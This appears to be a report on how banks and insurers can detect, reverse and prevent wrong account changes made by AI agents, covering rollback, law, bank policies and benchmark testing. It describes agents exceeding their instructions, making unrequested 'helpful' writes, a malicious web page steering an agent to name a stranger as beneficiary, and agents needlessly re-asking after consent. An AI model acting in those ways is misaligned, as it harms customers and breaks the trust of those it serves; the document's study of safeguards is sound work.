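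By default, Fokou's software saves at most 100 copies and keeps them for up to 30 days. This may suit the personal assistant on one computer that Fokou built, but at a company with 2,000 changes a day, 100 copies would cover only about 72 minutes. Fokou tested the design on 280 simulated attacks and measured how many it blocked, but not how well it restored data. Fokou acknowledges that saved copies cannot undo effects on outside systems, and recommends human approval for actions that have such effects.

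Restoring a copy can also destroy valid work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three methods on files that an agent had edited. In eight trials, someone else made a later edit before the recovery.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph (4 trials) | Later edit on the same line (4 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later edit every time | Erased the later edit every time |
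| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file for a person every time | Left the file for a person every time |
| Combine the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one every time | Left the file for a person every time |

They found the same in a small database. A reversal that first checked that the entry still held the agent's value restored that entry and left later changes to other entries alone. If someone had since changed the same entry, the reversal did nothing. These were a few trials on artificial data. The edits were made one after another, so the trials do not show what happens when two people edit at once, but they are enough to rule out restoring a customer's whole record as the normal method.

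A company can also delay saving the change. Metere's design holds a reversible change in temporary storage, then saves or discards it. For an account change, the code can store the new value as "pending" while every other system keeps using the old one. If the customer cancels before the change is saved, no other system has acted on the new value, so nothing needs repair.

The disadvantage of a delay is that an honest customer's old details stay in use until it ends. This can matter even for a beneficiary change, although nobody uses the beneficiary's name while the owner is alive. If the owner dies on the second day of a seven-day delay, the company may pay the person the owner had just removed. The company therefore needs a rule, set with legal advice, on whether a confirmed change takes effect on the day it is confirmed or the day it is saved.

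### Records with two sets of dates

To apply a rule of that kind, a record has to show both when a fact was true and when the company recorded it. Database engineers call such records bitemporal. After the bank corrects Tom's address on March 23, his history contains four rows:

| Address | Period in which it applied | Period in which the bank relied on this row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Orchard Road | From June 1, 2019 | June 3, 2019 to March 3, 2026 |
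| 8 Orchard Road | June 1, 2019 to March 3, 2026 | March 3 to March 23, 2026 |
| 15 Mill Lane | From March 3, 2026 | March 3 to March 23, 2026 |
| 8 Orchard Road | From June 1, 2019 | From March 23, 2026 |

The bank never deletes a row. When it corrects a mistake, it ends the period in the last column and adds a new row.

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the card went to Mill Lane on March 6. That day the bank relied on the second and third rows, which give Mill Lane as Tom's address from March 3. To learn where he really lived on March 6, the investigator uses the last row, which gives Orchard Road. With only one set of dates, the correction would either hide the mistake or make it look as if Tom had moved twice.

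Recording two sets of dates also helps when customers report a move late. If a customer says on April 10 that she moved on April 1, the bank can record both dates and look for anything it mailed to her old address in between.

### Chains of steps with paired repairs

Restoring Tom's address does not bring back his card. For effects like this, companies can use a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed for databases in *Sagas*. A long task could tie up parts of a database and make shorter tasks wait, so they proposed splitting it into a series of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work take place in between. If the saga cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to repair the effects of the completed steps.

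An address change could have these pairs:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Save the new address in the customer record | Write back the old address, if the new one is still there |
| Copy it to the card and statement systems | Copy the restored address to the same systems |
| Post a card | Block the card and post another |
| Post a statement | Tell the customer who may have seen it, and watch the account |

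Repairs normally run in reverse order, starting with the latest step. But if the wrong person has a card, the most urgent repair should come first, so the bank blocks the card before it corrects any address.

Compensation may not undo all of the damage. The measure in the last row of the table only limits what could happen next and doesn't undo anything.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model should choose the repair. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans a task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may pick the wrong repair or give it the wrong inputs. The objection seems decisive for account changes. A company has only a few dozen kinds of change, so engineers can write and test a repair for each. A model that misread the original request could also misread what needs fixing 20 days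 later.

Few research projects on agents deal with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Companies will therefore have to rely mostly on older database methods and their own tests.

### What to restore, keep and compensate on day 20

Before changing anything, the bank has to check that the caller is Tom. It should not rely on a code sent to his phone, because the number is only 12 days old. He can use the passkey he already had on March 3. Meanwhile, the bank can block the renewal card, since blocking it unnecessarily would cause little harm.

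| Item | Day | What the bank does on day 20 |
|---|---:|---|
| Postal address | 0 | **Restore** 8 Orchard Road in every system that received the wrong address |
| Renewal card | 3 | **Compensate** by blocking the card, refunding any purchases Tom did not make, and posting a new card |
| Account number in the card letter | 3 | **Compensate** by watching the account and offering Tom a new number; the bank cannot take the information back |
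| Phone number | 8 | **Keep** the new number |

If the bank restored Tom's whole record from a copy saved on day 0, it would bring back his old phone number. His phone company may later give that number to someone else, who would then receive his login codes. The bank should therefore restore only the address, and only if the address on record is still 15 Mill Lane, so that it doesn't overwrite a newer address if Tom moved again on day 12.

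The condition has to apply only to the address field. A typical database stores a customer's address and phone number in the same row, so if the check covered the whole row, a new phone number would prevent the address from being restored. An employee could still restore the address by hand, but not for thousands of customers after a repeated fault.

Keeping every later change can also be wrong. Suppose Tom's new phone number had been approved with a code that the bank posted to Mill Lane. Someone at the flat could have used that code, so the bank would have to check the phone number too. *Always-On Agents* suggests linking each outside effect to the record that justified it, so that a bad record leads to a limited list of things to check. In Tom's case, the list contains everything the bank posted to Mill Lane and every change that relied on that post. Tom actually approved the phone number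 with his passkey, so it is not on the list and can stay.

The US rule for card issuers described earlier may require the bank to send a notice about the replacement card to Tom's former address, because the card was requested soon after an address change. After the correction, the former address is the holiday flat, so a program that applied the rule mechanically would send the flat's next guests a notice that a new card was on its way. The rule also allows the bank to use a means of contact that Tom had already agreed to, which is clearly better here.

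Finally, the bank records the correction in new entries linked to AC-0417 and leaves the original entry unchanged. It should also search for other customers whose messages contained a temporary address, since the agent may have made the same mistake with them.

### When restoring the record is not enough

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems for cancelling or reversing agents' actions, with a standard way to request a cancellation or reversal. Banks already cancel some fraudulent payments, and social networks take down posts. The paper raises the questions of how to make such systems easier to use, extend them to other fields, and handle many more requests if agents often fail or attackers often hijack them.

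It also predicts resistance to reversals, because a merchant cannot plan its stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments may therefore have to require reversals, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. A company can restore its own account records without anyone's agreement, but it depends on others to recover money that has left.

Restoring a customer's old bank details protects future payments but does not recover a payout that a thief has already moved to other accounts. The company can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever money is left, and then has to decide whether to repay the customer itself.

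If an agent discloses an account number, the company can issue a new one to make the old one less useful to a thief, but it has no similar remedy for a date of birth or the location of a survivor's new home. The company's privacy staff also need to decide whether the law requires them to report the disclosure.

If the account owner has died, nobody can ask them which beneficiary they wanted, so restoring the earlier name could take money from the right person. The company should stop the payment, preserve the log and the original conversation, and leave the decision to its lawyers or a court.

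*Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists rollback abuse as an open question. A thief who has lost control of an account can claim that the owner's new phone number is a mistake and ask for the old one back. An abusive former partner may make a similar claim about an address. A rollback is itself a write action, so it should need at least the same identity check and confirmation as the original change. The company can make an exception when the customer presses "undo" within a few minutes, in the same login session, and no other system has used the new value.

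Easy rollbacks can also make people careless. The paper warns that developers may put less effort into oversight, and users may watch their agents less closely, if someone else bears the cost of reversing mistakes. It suggests insurance premiums or deductibles as a remedy. These make sense for the company that chose the agent and set its limits, but it would be unfair to charge Tom, who had no say in either.

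### How a customer can dispute a change

Tom could report his problem because he was expecting a card. Many customers will know only that something looks wrong, so each notice and receipt should include the change number and a way to dispute it without logging in. A dispute could then proceed as follows:

1. The customer gives the change number or describes the problem. The agent opens a case and blocks any payout or card that depends on the disputed change.
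2. An employee who did not approve the change reads the log and the original messages. The agent's summary is not enough.
3. The employee checks the customer's identity, restores what is safe to restore, and looks for other effects.
4. The company explains its decision in writing, with the old and new values, the time, and the evidence that the customer made or confirmed the request.
5. If the customer disagrees, the company provides a second review and the name of an outside body that can hear the complaint.

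The company should set a deadline for each step and publish it. In the UK, customers can take most complaints about financial firms to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the firm has not resolved them within eight weeks. Data protection law in the EU and UK gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally within a month of asking. In the US, the federal rights to dispute card charges and electronic transfers apply only once money has moved, so they would cover purchases made with Tom's card but not the address change that sent the card to the wrong place.

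Shi and DiFranzo found a clear way for people to challenge an agent's action in only one of the 63 public documents they examined. They add that developers, auditors, customers and other affected people need different information about the same action. A developer may need the full sequence of tool calls, while another person affected by the change may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the company claims for it, who is responsible, and how to get it corrected.

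A beneficiary whom an agent has removed by mistake has no login, receives no notice and may not know that the policy exists. While the owner is alive, the company usually cannot tell her about an ordinary designation without breaching the owner's privacy. An irrevocable beneficiary has a stronger claim to be told, because the owner needs her consent to remove her. After the owner's death, either kind of beneficiary should be able to ask for a review before the company pays anyone.

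### The error-correction rule in US law

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets customers undo some mistakes they make with automated systems. The Arizona Legislature's version is *Effect of change or error*. The rule applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term that covers ordinary automated programs as well as AI agents.

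The individual can cancel the effect of the error if the electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must also:

- promptly tell the other party about the error and that they did not intend to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything of value they received, following the other party's reasonable instructions
- not have used or benefited from what they received

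Suppose a customer types "51 Mill Lane" instead of "15", and the company's agent saves the address without showing it to her again. If the rule covers this kind of change, she can cancel it by reporting the error promptly, and she has nothing to return. If a screen instead displayed "51 Mill Lane" and let her go back, she had an opportunity to correct the error and cannot use this part of the rule. The company would need its record of the confirmation screen to prove she had that opportunity.

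The rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes. If the customer types "15" and the agent saves "51", the general law of mistake and the parties' contract normally decide the outcome. Another provision of Section 10 applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and it would have caught the error, that party can cancel the error's effect.

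Tom's case involves both kinds of mistake. The agent misread his request, and he then confirmed a screen that displayed the wrong change. He probably can't use the rule for individuals' errors because of the confirmation screen. But the bank has no good reason to hold him to an address where he never lived, and correcting it takes far less work than arguing about it.

Another section of the Act covers customers who deny making a request. An electronic record counts as a person's act only if that person, or someone or something acting for them, was responsible for it. A company can prove this in any way, including by showing how well its security procedure works. A passkey is therefore much better evidence than a correct date of birth. The Act also makes an electronic record unenforceable against a recipient if the sender prevented them from saving or printing it, which is another reason to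 give customers a receipt they can keep.

A company's terms and conditions cannot remove the protection for individuals who make errors. If the company lets an agent save changes without giving the customer a chance to review them, a clause making every change final will not stop the customer from relying on that protection.

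## Handling changes requested by a customer's own AI agent

A request to change account data can come from the account owner, a thief, or the customer's own AI agent, such as Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. The company should not treat the customer's agent as a thief, because the customer chose it and may depend on it, but the agent can still make changes that the customer did not want.

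### Why a shared password hides the agent

Suppose Elena Ruiz gives her AI agent her bank login and tells it, "Make sure I never miss a message from the bank." The agent logs in and finds that the bank emails her at an address she rarely checks, so it replaces that address with one it monitors for her. She may be pleased, or she may have wanted only a daily summary. Either way, the bank now sends her password-reset links to an inbox that another firm's software reads.

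The bank received the right username and password and a valid email address, so it logged Elena as the requester. Her actual words are in a chat the bank cannot see. Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that an agent with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

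Hunton adds that this kind of access defeats multi-factor authentication by design. This is true of one-time codes, which the agent can read in the customer's inbox or ask her to pass on, but less so of a passkey on her phone, because she has to unlock the phone herself.

Banks can sometimes recognize software by how it moves through a website or which network it connects from. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. But even when a bank detects that software changed a customer's email address, it still doesn't know whether the customer wanted the change.

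An agent that controls the browser can also press "Make this change" on a confirmation screen. For a sensitive edit, the company therefore has to ask for something the agent does not have, such as the customer's passkey.

### What the banks did in late 2026

Three banks and the brokerage Charles Schwab acted between October 13 and 20, according to National Law Review (2026). The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describes Bank of America's position, and WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) reports PNC's change, the most recent.

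| Firm | Position on outside agents | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13: no outside agents in customers' accounts | October 27, 2026 or January 1, 2027 (reports differ) |
| Bank of America | October 14: limited access to deposits while it works out who is liable | A warning against sharing logins, with no reported effective date |
| Citi | October 16: no logins or direct transactions by agents | November 2026 |
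| Charles Schwab | October 16: blocks unauthorized agents | None reported |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but customers use agents at their own risk | November 24, 2026 |
| PNC | No transactions by agents unless PNC permits them | December 19, 2026 |

The effective date of JPMorgan's new agreement is uncertain. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (More) reports that it took effect on October 27, while National Law Review gives January 1, 2027. The agreement may have separate dates for new and existing customers, but neither source mentions this.

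Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) only reserves the right to restrict or block certain outside tools, although some press reports list the bank among those that block agents.

JPMorgan, Citi, Schwab and Wells Fargo still let customers share data through open banking, in which a bank sends account information directly to another firm with the customer's permission. The other firm can read a balance this way but cannot move money. Schwab is also developing a connection that uses the Model Context Protocol. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol does not itself restrict a connection to reading data, so Schwab has to set that limit through the permissions it grants.

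Most of these announcements are about logins and payments. A ban on agent logins also stops an agent from editing an address online, but a ban on "transactions", which PNC's terms reportedly include, may not clearly cover changing a phone number. A company writing its own terms should therefore name account changes separately.

### Which reports the banks have confirmed

The banks' policies are on record, but the reports of agents exceeding their instructions come from unnamed sources. On October 22, Axios reported that banks had detected agents inside customers' accounts, that some seemed to act beyond what users had asked, and that some had contacted bank call centres. Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but according to IBTimes UK, only Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions.

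A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, although it had started blocking outside agents. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, estimated roughly 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week, and says in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* that "it's not many". Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

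Agents may plausibly exceed their instructions at times. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical agent that is told to buy something with a card that has no credit left, and moves money from another account to complete the purchase. A bank that cannot see an agent's instructions cannot easily count such cases, so any figure based only on banks' records would be doubtful.

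### Terms that make the agent's acts the customer's

Several of the new agreements allow a company to act on an agent's request without checking what the customer wanted. Under Wells Fargo's terms, for example, requests through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". This wording is broad enough to include a change of address.

Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online agreement in November. According to More, Citi may treat an agent's action as authorized even if the agent misunderstood the customer or exceeded its authority. It may do the same if the customer's login leaks from the AI service and someone else uses it. Citi does not have to investigate whether an action went against the customer's instructions, although these terms are subject to applicable law.

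Banks have a reasonable argument against having to refund every mistake by a customer's agent. The customer chose the agent, and the bank had no say in how it works. A dishonest customer could also make a payment and then blame the software. But customers cannot inspect the model or negotiate the bank's terms, and the firm that built the agent may have excluded its own liability too. If neither the bank nor that firm is liable, the customer bears the whole loss from a mistake she had little chance of preventing.

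### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E is a US rule that limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers out of their accounts. A customer whose card or login is stolen and used usually loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

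A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this holds even when a relative or colleague exceeds the authority she gave. CBA, a trade association for US retail banks, argues in a white paper that the limits on consumers' liability may therefore not apply when agents are involved.

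Courts may not agree. The regulation refers to a "person", and an AI agent is not legally a person. A court might treat the agent's provider as the person who received the login, or decide that the customer made the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool. Either way, she would probably bear the loss. Her position is stronger if a thief steals the login from the provider, because she never gave it to the thief. Citi's clause on leaked logins may be unenforceable in that case, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers.

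| Event | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| An agent changes an address, phone number or beneficiary | Not covered, because no money moves |
| An agent with the customer's login pays the wrong person | The customer bears the loss |
| A thief steals the login from the agent's provider and takes money | The limits on the customer's loss apply |
| An agent makes a payment after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its instructions | The limits apply |
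| A life insurer pays the wrong beneficiary | Not covered, because the money does not come out of a consumer's bank account |

Suppose Elena's AI agent updates her bank profile with an old phone number it found in her email. Regulation E does not apply to this edit. A month later, the stranger who now has that number receives a login code and transfers $3,000 to himself. Elena never gave him access, so the transfer is probably unauthorized and Regulation E's limits on her liability apply. If the agent had sent the $3,000 to the wrong account, she would probably have lost all of it.

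Who is responsible for the edit itself depends on the contract and general law. A company can avoid most disputes by promising to restore the correct address, whether the customer or her agent made the mistake.

### The arguments for and against blocking

The security case against sharing passwords with an agent is strong, because a password also gives access to everything the customer did not want the agent to touch. If criminals broke into one provider that stored many customers' passwords, they could take over accounts at several banks. Hunton also warns of prompt injection and of criminals' bots that pose as legitimate agents.

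Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1 percent, and an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, according to PYMNTS. The security concerns may still be valid, but this motive is a reason to doubt that a total ban on agents moving money is only about safety. The motive hardly applies to address changes, which do not take deposits away from a bank.

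Customers have good reasons to want an assistant that works across all their accounts. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) suggests that personal agents could help households manage their daily finances and build long-term security. A bank's own assistant is unlikely to recommend a competitor's savings account.

The choice of assistant matters even more for some customers with disabilities. A blind customer may have an assistant that already describes websites the way she prefers, and someone who cannot use a keyboard may find one familiar voice assistant easier to use than six banking apps. If companies block these tools, these customers may have to give a relative or carer their password, which creates the same problem and leaves less evidence of who did what. Disability law in the US and UK requires many businesses to make reasonable adjustments for customers, but it is unclear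 whether that includes accepting a particular AI agent.

Banks and software firms had a similar dispute in 2019 over budgeting apps that logged in with customers' passwords. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes Cushion, an app that logged in to users' accounts and disputed bank fees for them. One bank wanted Cushion to switch to an approved data connection, but Cushion's founder feared that the app could then no longer dispute fees. A read-only connection for AI agents is safer than a shared password, but it has the same limitation because the agent can't use it to complete a form for the customer.

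According to TheBlaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), David Sacks, a technology investor who wants banks to support customers' agents, calls read-only access a sensible interim step. He also says companies should be careful about full write access with the customer's own login. The two sides therefore seem to agree on the next step but disagree about how much access agents should eventually have.

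### Giving the agent its own limited access

A company can let an agent do more than read without accepting a shared password. Under limited delegated access, the agent has credentials of its own, which work only for the tasks the customer has chosen:

1. The agent sends the customer to the company's own website or app, where she logs in with her passkey. The agent never receives her login.
2. The company lists the permissions the agent has asked for, and she can refuse any of them.
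3. The company issues a token, a digital pass that names the customer, the agent, the permissions and an expiry date.
4. The agent presents the token with each request. The company's code rejects anything outside the permissions, and the audit trail records both the customer and the agent.
5. If the customer cancels the token on the website or by phone, the agent's next request fails.

The company can also tie the token to a cryptographic key that the agent's provider holds, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

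Companies already use parts of this design. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) gives a person who helps with an account a separate username and password, with permission either just to view the account or also to make transactions. Robinhood, a US brokerage, keeps the money an agent can use in a separate account with spending limits and a one-tap shutoff, according to XOOMAR, which cites American Banker. American Express lets Muse users grant, limit and revoke the agent's access, according to Sacks.

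Giving a customer's agent its own credentials does not determine who is responsible for its actions. Wells Fargo treats a human delegate's transactions as authorized even if the customer did not want them, and Robinhood's users accept all the risk of their agent's orders. But separate credentials do let the company see which agent acted and whether that agent had permission, so the company should bear the loss if its own code accepts a request outside the token's limits.

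A token that cannot start a transfer may also protect the customer's rights under Regulation E. The exception for shared logins applies when the customer hands over an "access device", meaning something that can be used to make electronic transfers. A token for reading a policy is probably not an access device.

Revoking an agent's access has to work quickly. Hunton recommends that bank staff record the agent's name and provider when a customer asks to end its access, and that banks be able to replace her credentials and reset the devices registered to her account. Both of these abilities matter if she has also shared her password, because the agent could still log in as her after its token is cancelled.

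Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent signal to a company that it is acting for a customer. This would help honest agents identify themselves, but the company would still need proof that the customer had given the agent permission.

US law does not yet require companies to offer this kind of access. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 open banking rule would have required banks to share customers' data with firms the customers authorize. A court blocked its enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. The original rule dealt with access to data, so it would not require a bank to let an agent edit an address even if it took effect.

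### An agent that drafts a beneficiary form but cannot submit it

Elena also has a life insurance policy. Her husband Marco is first in line for the full amount, and her sister Sofia is the only backup. Elena gives her assistant this access:

| Setting | Elena's choice |
|---|---|
| Read | Policy 6138: amount of cover, premiums, and beneficiaries' names and shares |
| Draft | A beneficiary form for policy 6138 |
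| Not permitted | Submitting the form, changing contact or payout details, and extending its own access |
| Expiry | 30 days |

A customer tells her AI agent, "Add my brother Luis to my life insurance, equal with Sofia." The agent reads the policy and drafts a form that names Sofia and Luis as primary beneficiaries with 50 percent each. It missed that Sofia is only a backup beneficiary, so the draft removes Marco, the current primary beneficiary.

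The insurer's code checks that the shares total 100 percent and that anyone else whose consent is required has given it. It saves the form as a draft and leaves the current designation in force. If the agent tries to submit the form, the code rejects the request because the agent's token does not include permission to submit.

The insurer then sends a notice to Elena's phone. She opens the insurer's app, which shows the current and proposed beneficiaries side by side and warns her that Marco would receive nothing. She presses "Something is wrong" and tells the agent that she meant the backup beneficiaries. The agent's second draft keeps Marco as the primary beneficiary and gives Sofia and Luis half each as backups. Elena approves it with her passkey. The insurer saves the change and records that the agent drafted it and Elena submitted it.

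The same limits help if a malicious web page causes the agent to name a stranger, because the name appears in the draft and Elena has a chance to reject it. The insurer should allow only one open draft per policy so that a faulty agent cannot flood her with requests.

Letting the agent read account data can also cause harm. The agent's provider learns who would receive the money if Elena died, and the insurer cannot control what the provider does with that information. The insurer can therefore leave out details the agent does not need, such as the beneficiaries' dates of birth and addresses.

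An abandoned draft can also lead to a dispute. If Elena dies before approving the second draft, Luis might argue that it proves what she wanted, while Sofia would point out that Elena never submitted it. The insurer should mark every draft as unconfirmed, tell Elena that it has no effect yet, and remind her before it expires.

If Elena is blind, the insurer has to make the comparison work with her screen reader, or have an employee read it to her over the phone. Her agent can help her prepare the form, but it should not be her only way of learning what the form contains.

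## Testing the agent before and after release

Any of the safeguards described so far can fail in use. A company can look for failures by testing the agent with simulated customers before release and by checking the real changes it makes afterwards.

### Five separate measurements

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 simulated requests and get 970 right. The first agent's 30 failures are requests it needlessly passed to an employee, which wastes some staff time. The second agent saved a wrong address 30 times, which may send bank cards to strangers. Both agents score 97 percent, so the company needs a separate figure for each kind of failure.

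| Measure | What counts | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong writes | The agent changes the wrong record, saves the wrong value or makes a change nobody requested | All changes the agent makes |
| Missed writes | The agent leaves a valid request undone, whatever it tells the customer | All valid requests |
| Writes without valid authority | The agent makes a change without the required identity check, confirmation or consent | All changes the agent makes |
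| Needless confirmations | The agent asks again after a clear yes, or asks about a change that needs no confirmation | All valid requests |
| Successful attacks | A hostile request leads to a forbidden change or disclosure | All hostile attempts |

If an agent correctly refuses 99 out of 100 requests and makes a wrong change in response to the other, its error rate is 1 percent per request but 100 percent per change.

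Changes made without valid authority are easy to overlook because the new value may be exactly what the customer wanted, so a tester has to check the order of events as well as the final record. In one useful test, the tester approves a payout, replaces the account's phone number, changes it back, and then lets the payout proceed. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, restoring the earlier value does not revive the old approval, so the system should check the payout again.

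The company should also count mistakes that a later safeguard catches. If the agent proposes the wrong address and the customer corrects it, the record is right, but the next customer may not notice a similar mistake.

### How the τ-bench tests work

Many researchers measure customer-service agents with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) or tests that grew out of it. *τ-bench* gives an agent a set of tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The agent can reach that state by any route, but it gets no credit for a fluent conversation if the record is wrong.

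The first version of τ-bench covered a retailer and an airline. In 2025, τ²-bench added telephone support, where the customer can also use tools, such as the settings on a phone. Barres, one of the developers, dates τ³-bench to March 18, 2026. It adds the simulated bank from *τ-Knowledge*, tests of voice agents, and corrections to older tasks.

The 97 bank tasks need an average of 9.5 tool calls each. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze the cards in it. An agent that does this fails the task, because the bank's rules and the transaction history require it to cancel a card instead.

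Comparing the final database with the expected one catches wrong and missed writes but scores both as zero. It can also miss an unauthorized write. If the agent changes an address correctly but without asking for the required confirmation, the databases still match. The comparison also doesn't penalize an agent for asking "are you sure?" five times.

A test's expected answers can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline test keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The others had faults such as wrong passenger details, or an expected answer that required the agent to cancel a flight against policy. If a company writes its own tests, someone other than the test writer needs to check the expected answers.

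### Success in every attempt

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. This matters to a company because many customers make the same request, and each expects the right result. If an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or about 66 percent

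Real failures are less random than this. In March 2026, one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 24.7 percent of its attempts in the simulated bank, and completed 13 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, the model would probably not have completed any task all four times. It reliably handled some requests and repeatedly failed at others. A company can find these failures by testing, but until it does, they affect every customer who makes such a request.

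### What the latest scores show

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks. When it attempted each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. Sierra, which develops the tests, now says on its *τ-Knowledge* page that leading models routinely score above 80 percent on single attempts in the airline, retail and telephone tests.

Banking scores are lower but have risen quickly. The best result in March 2026 was 25.5 percent. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent and succeeded on all four attempts at 20.6 percent of tasks. The most recent scores, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, are 51.3 percent for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7 percent for Grok 4.6 and 50.5 percent for Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so different conditions may account for part of the increase.

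Most tasks in this bank need many correct steps, so a score of 51 percent does not mean that the model gets half of all address changes wrong. A model that got each step right 93 percent of the time would complete about half of tasks with nine or ten steps. It should do better on simple changes, but only testing those changes can show by how much.

A company can learn more from how an agent fails than from its score. τ-Knowledge reports that in about 4 percent of failures, the agent believed a customer's false claim without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had already approved a dispute. In about 5 percent, it carried out requests in an order that made a later one impossible. Inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions accounted for about 23 percent. Even when given all the necessary documents, the best model in March completed only 39.7 percent of attempts, so better search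 alone would not have solved the problem.

Sierra also reports that many models make the expected change and then add another that seems helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card. In account servicing, the extra change is an unauthorized write, which code can block by requiring a separate confirmation for each change.

### A second look before each write

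Having the agent reconsider every change before making it would slow down simple requests. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, July 2026) tested a more selective method on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench.

After each customer message, the agent's own language model labels the conversation simple or complex. A conversation is complex if, for example, the customer wants several changes that affect one another, or says "exchange it if you have my size, otherwise refund me". Once the model chooses "complex", the rest of the conversation follows a stricter procedure:

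1. The agent may ask about conflicting instructions before it acts.
2. When the agent proposes a write, the system pauses it. The system treats every such write as irreversible.
3. The same model, with more time to reason, checks the record and the values. It also checks whether the write would break an earlier condition or block something else the customer wants.
4. The model then keeps the write, corrects it, asks the customer a question or drops it.

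Separate guards block writes that contradict the records the agent has already retrieved, or that use the wrong tool.

This kind of check could help when a bank customer wants a replacement card sent to her old home before the agent updates her address. If the agent changes the address first, the card may go to the wrong place. But the model may repeat its own misreading, so the check supplements comparing exact values in code.

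**Asking again after consent.** Some agents ask for confirmation, get a yes, and then ask again instead of making the change. In one airline task, the customer accepted a new itinerary, but the ordinary agent kept discussing where to send the refund and never changed the booking. When Chen and colleagues' system detects a repeated request, it prompts the agent to make the approved tool call. The check's instructions also say, "Do not replace a valid write with another confirmation request."

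The main results do not isolate the effect of this nudge. Letting a model decide what counts as consent would also be risky for account changes, because the nudge could lead the agent to save a beneficiary after a vague "yes, I think so." A company can avoid this by triggering the nudge only when its code holds an unexpired confirmation of the exact values to be saved. By then, the code can usually save the change itself, without another decision by the agent.

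### What the July study found

Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed if the agent succeeded at least three times. They expected improvements mainly on tasks with conflicting or connected demands, which they identified from the ordinary agent's conversations. The figures below for the other tasks are the totals minus the figures for these tasks.

| Test and agent | Conflict tasks: ordinary agent | Conflict tasks: new method | Other tasks: ordinary agent | Other tasks: new method |
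|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 | 37 of 61 | 45 of 61 | 30 of 53 | 29 of 53 |
| Retail, ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 of 61 | 53 of 61 | 48 of 53 | 36 of 53 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.5, newer simulated customer | 41 of 61 | 45 of 61 | 48 of 53 | 48 of 53 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.5 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Airline, ChatGPT 5.5 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The method improved results on conflict tasks in all five comparisons. However, ChatGPT 5.5 passed 12 fewer of the other retail tasks. Chen and colleagues say that combining easy and difficult tasks can hide the method's benefit, but this cannot explain a decline. The decline is especially puzzling because they also report that none of the other retail tasks entered the stricter procedure. Until somebody explains it, a company that adds such a check should retest its simple requests as well as its difficult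 ones.

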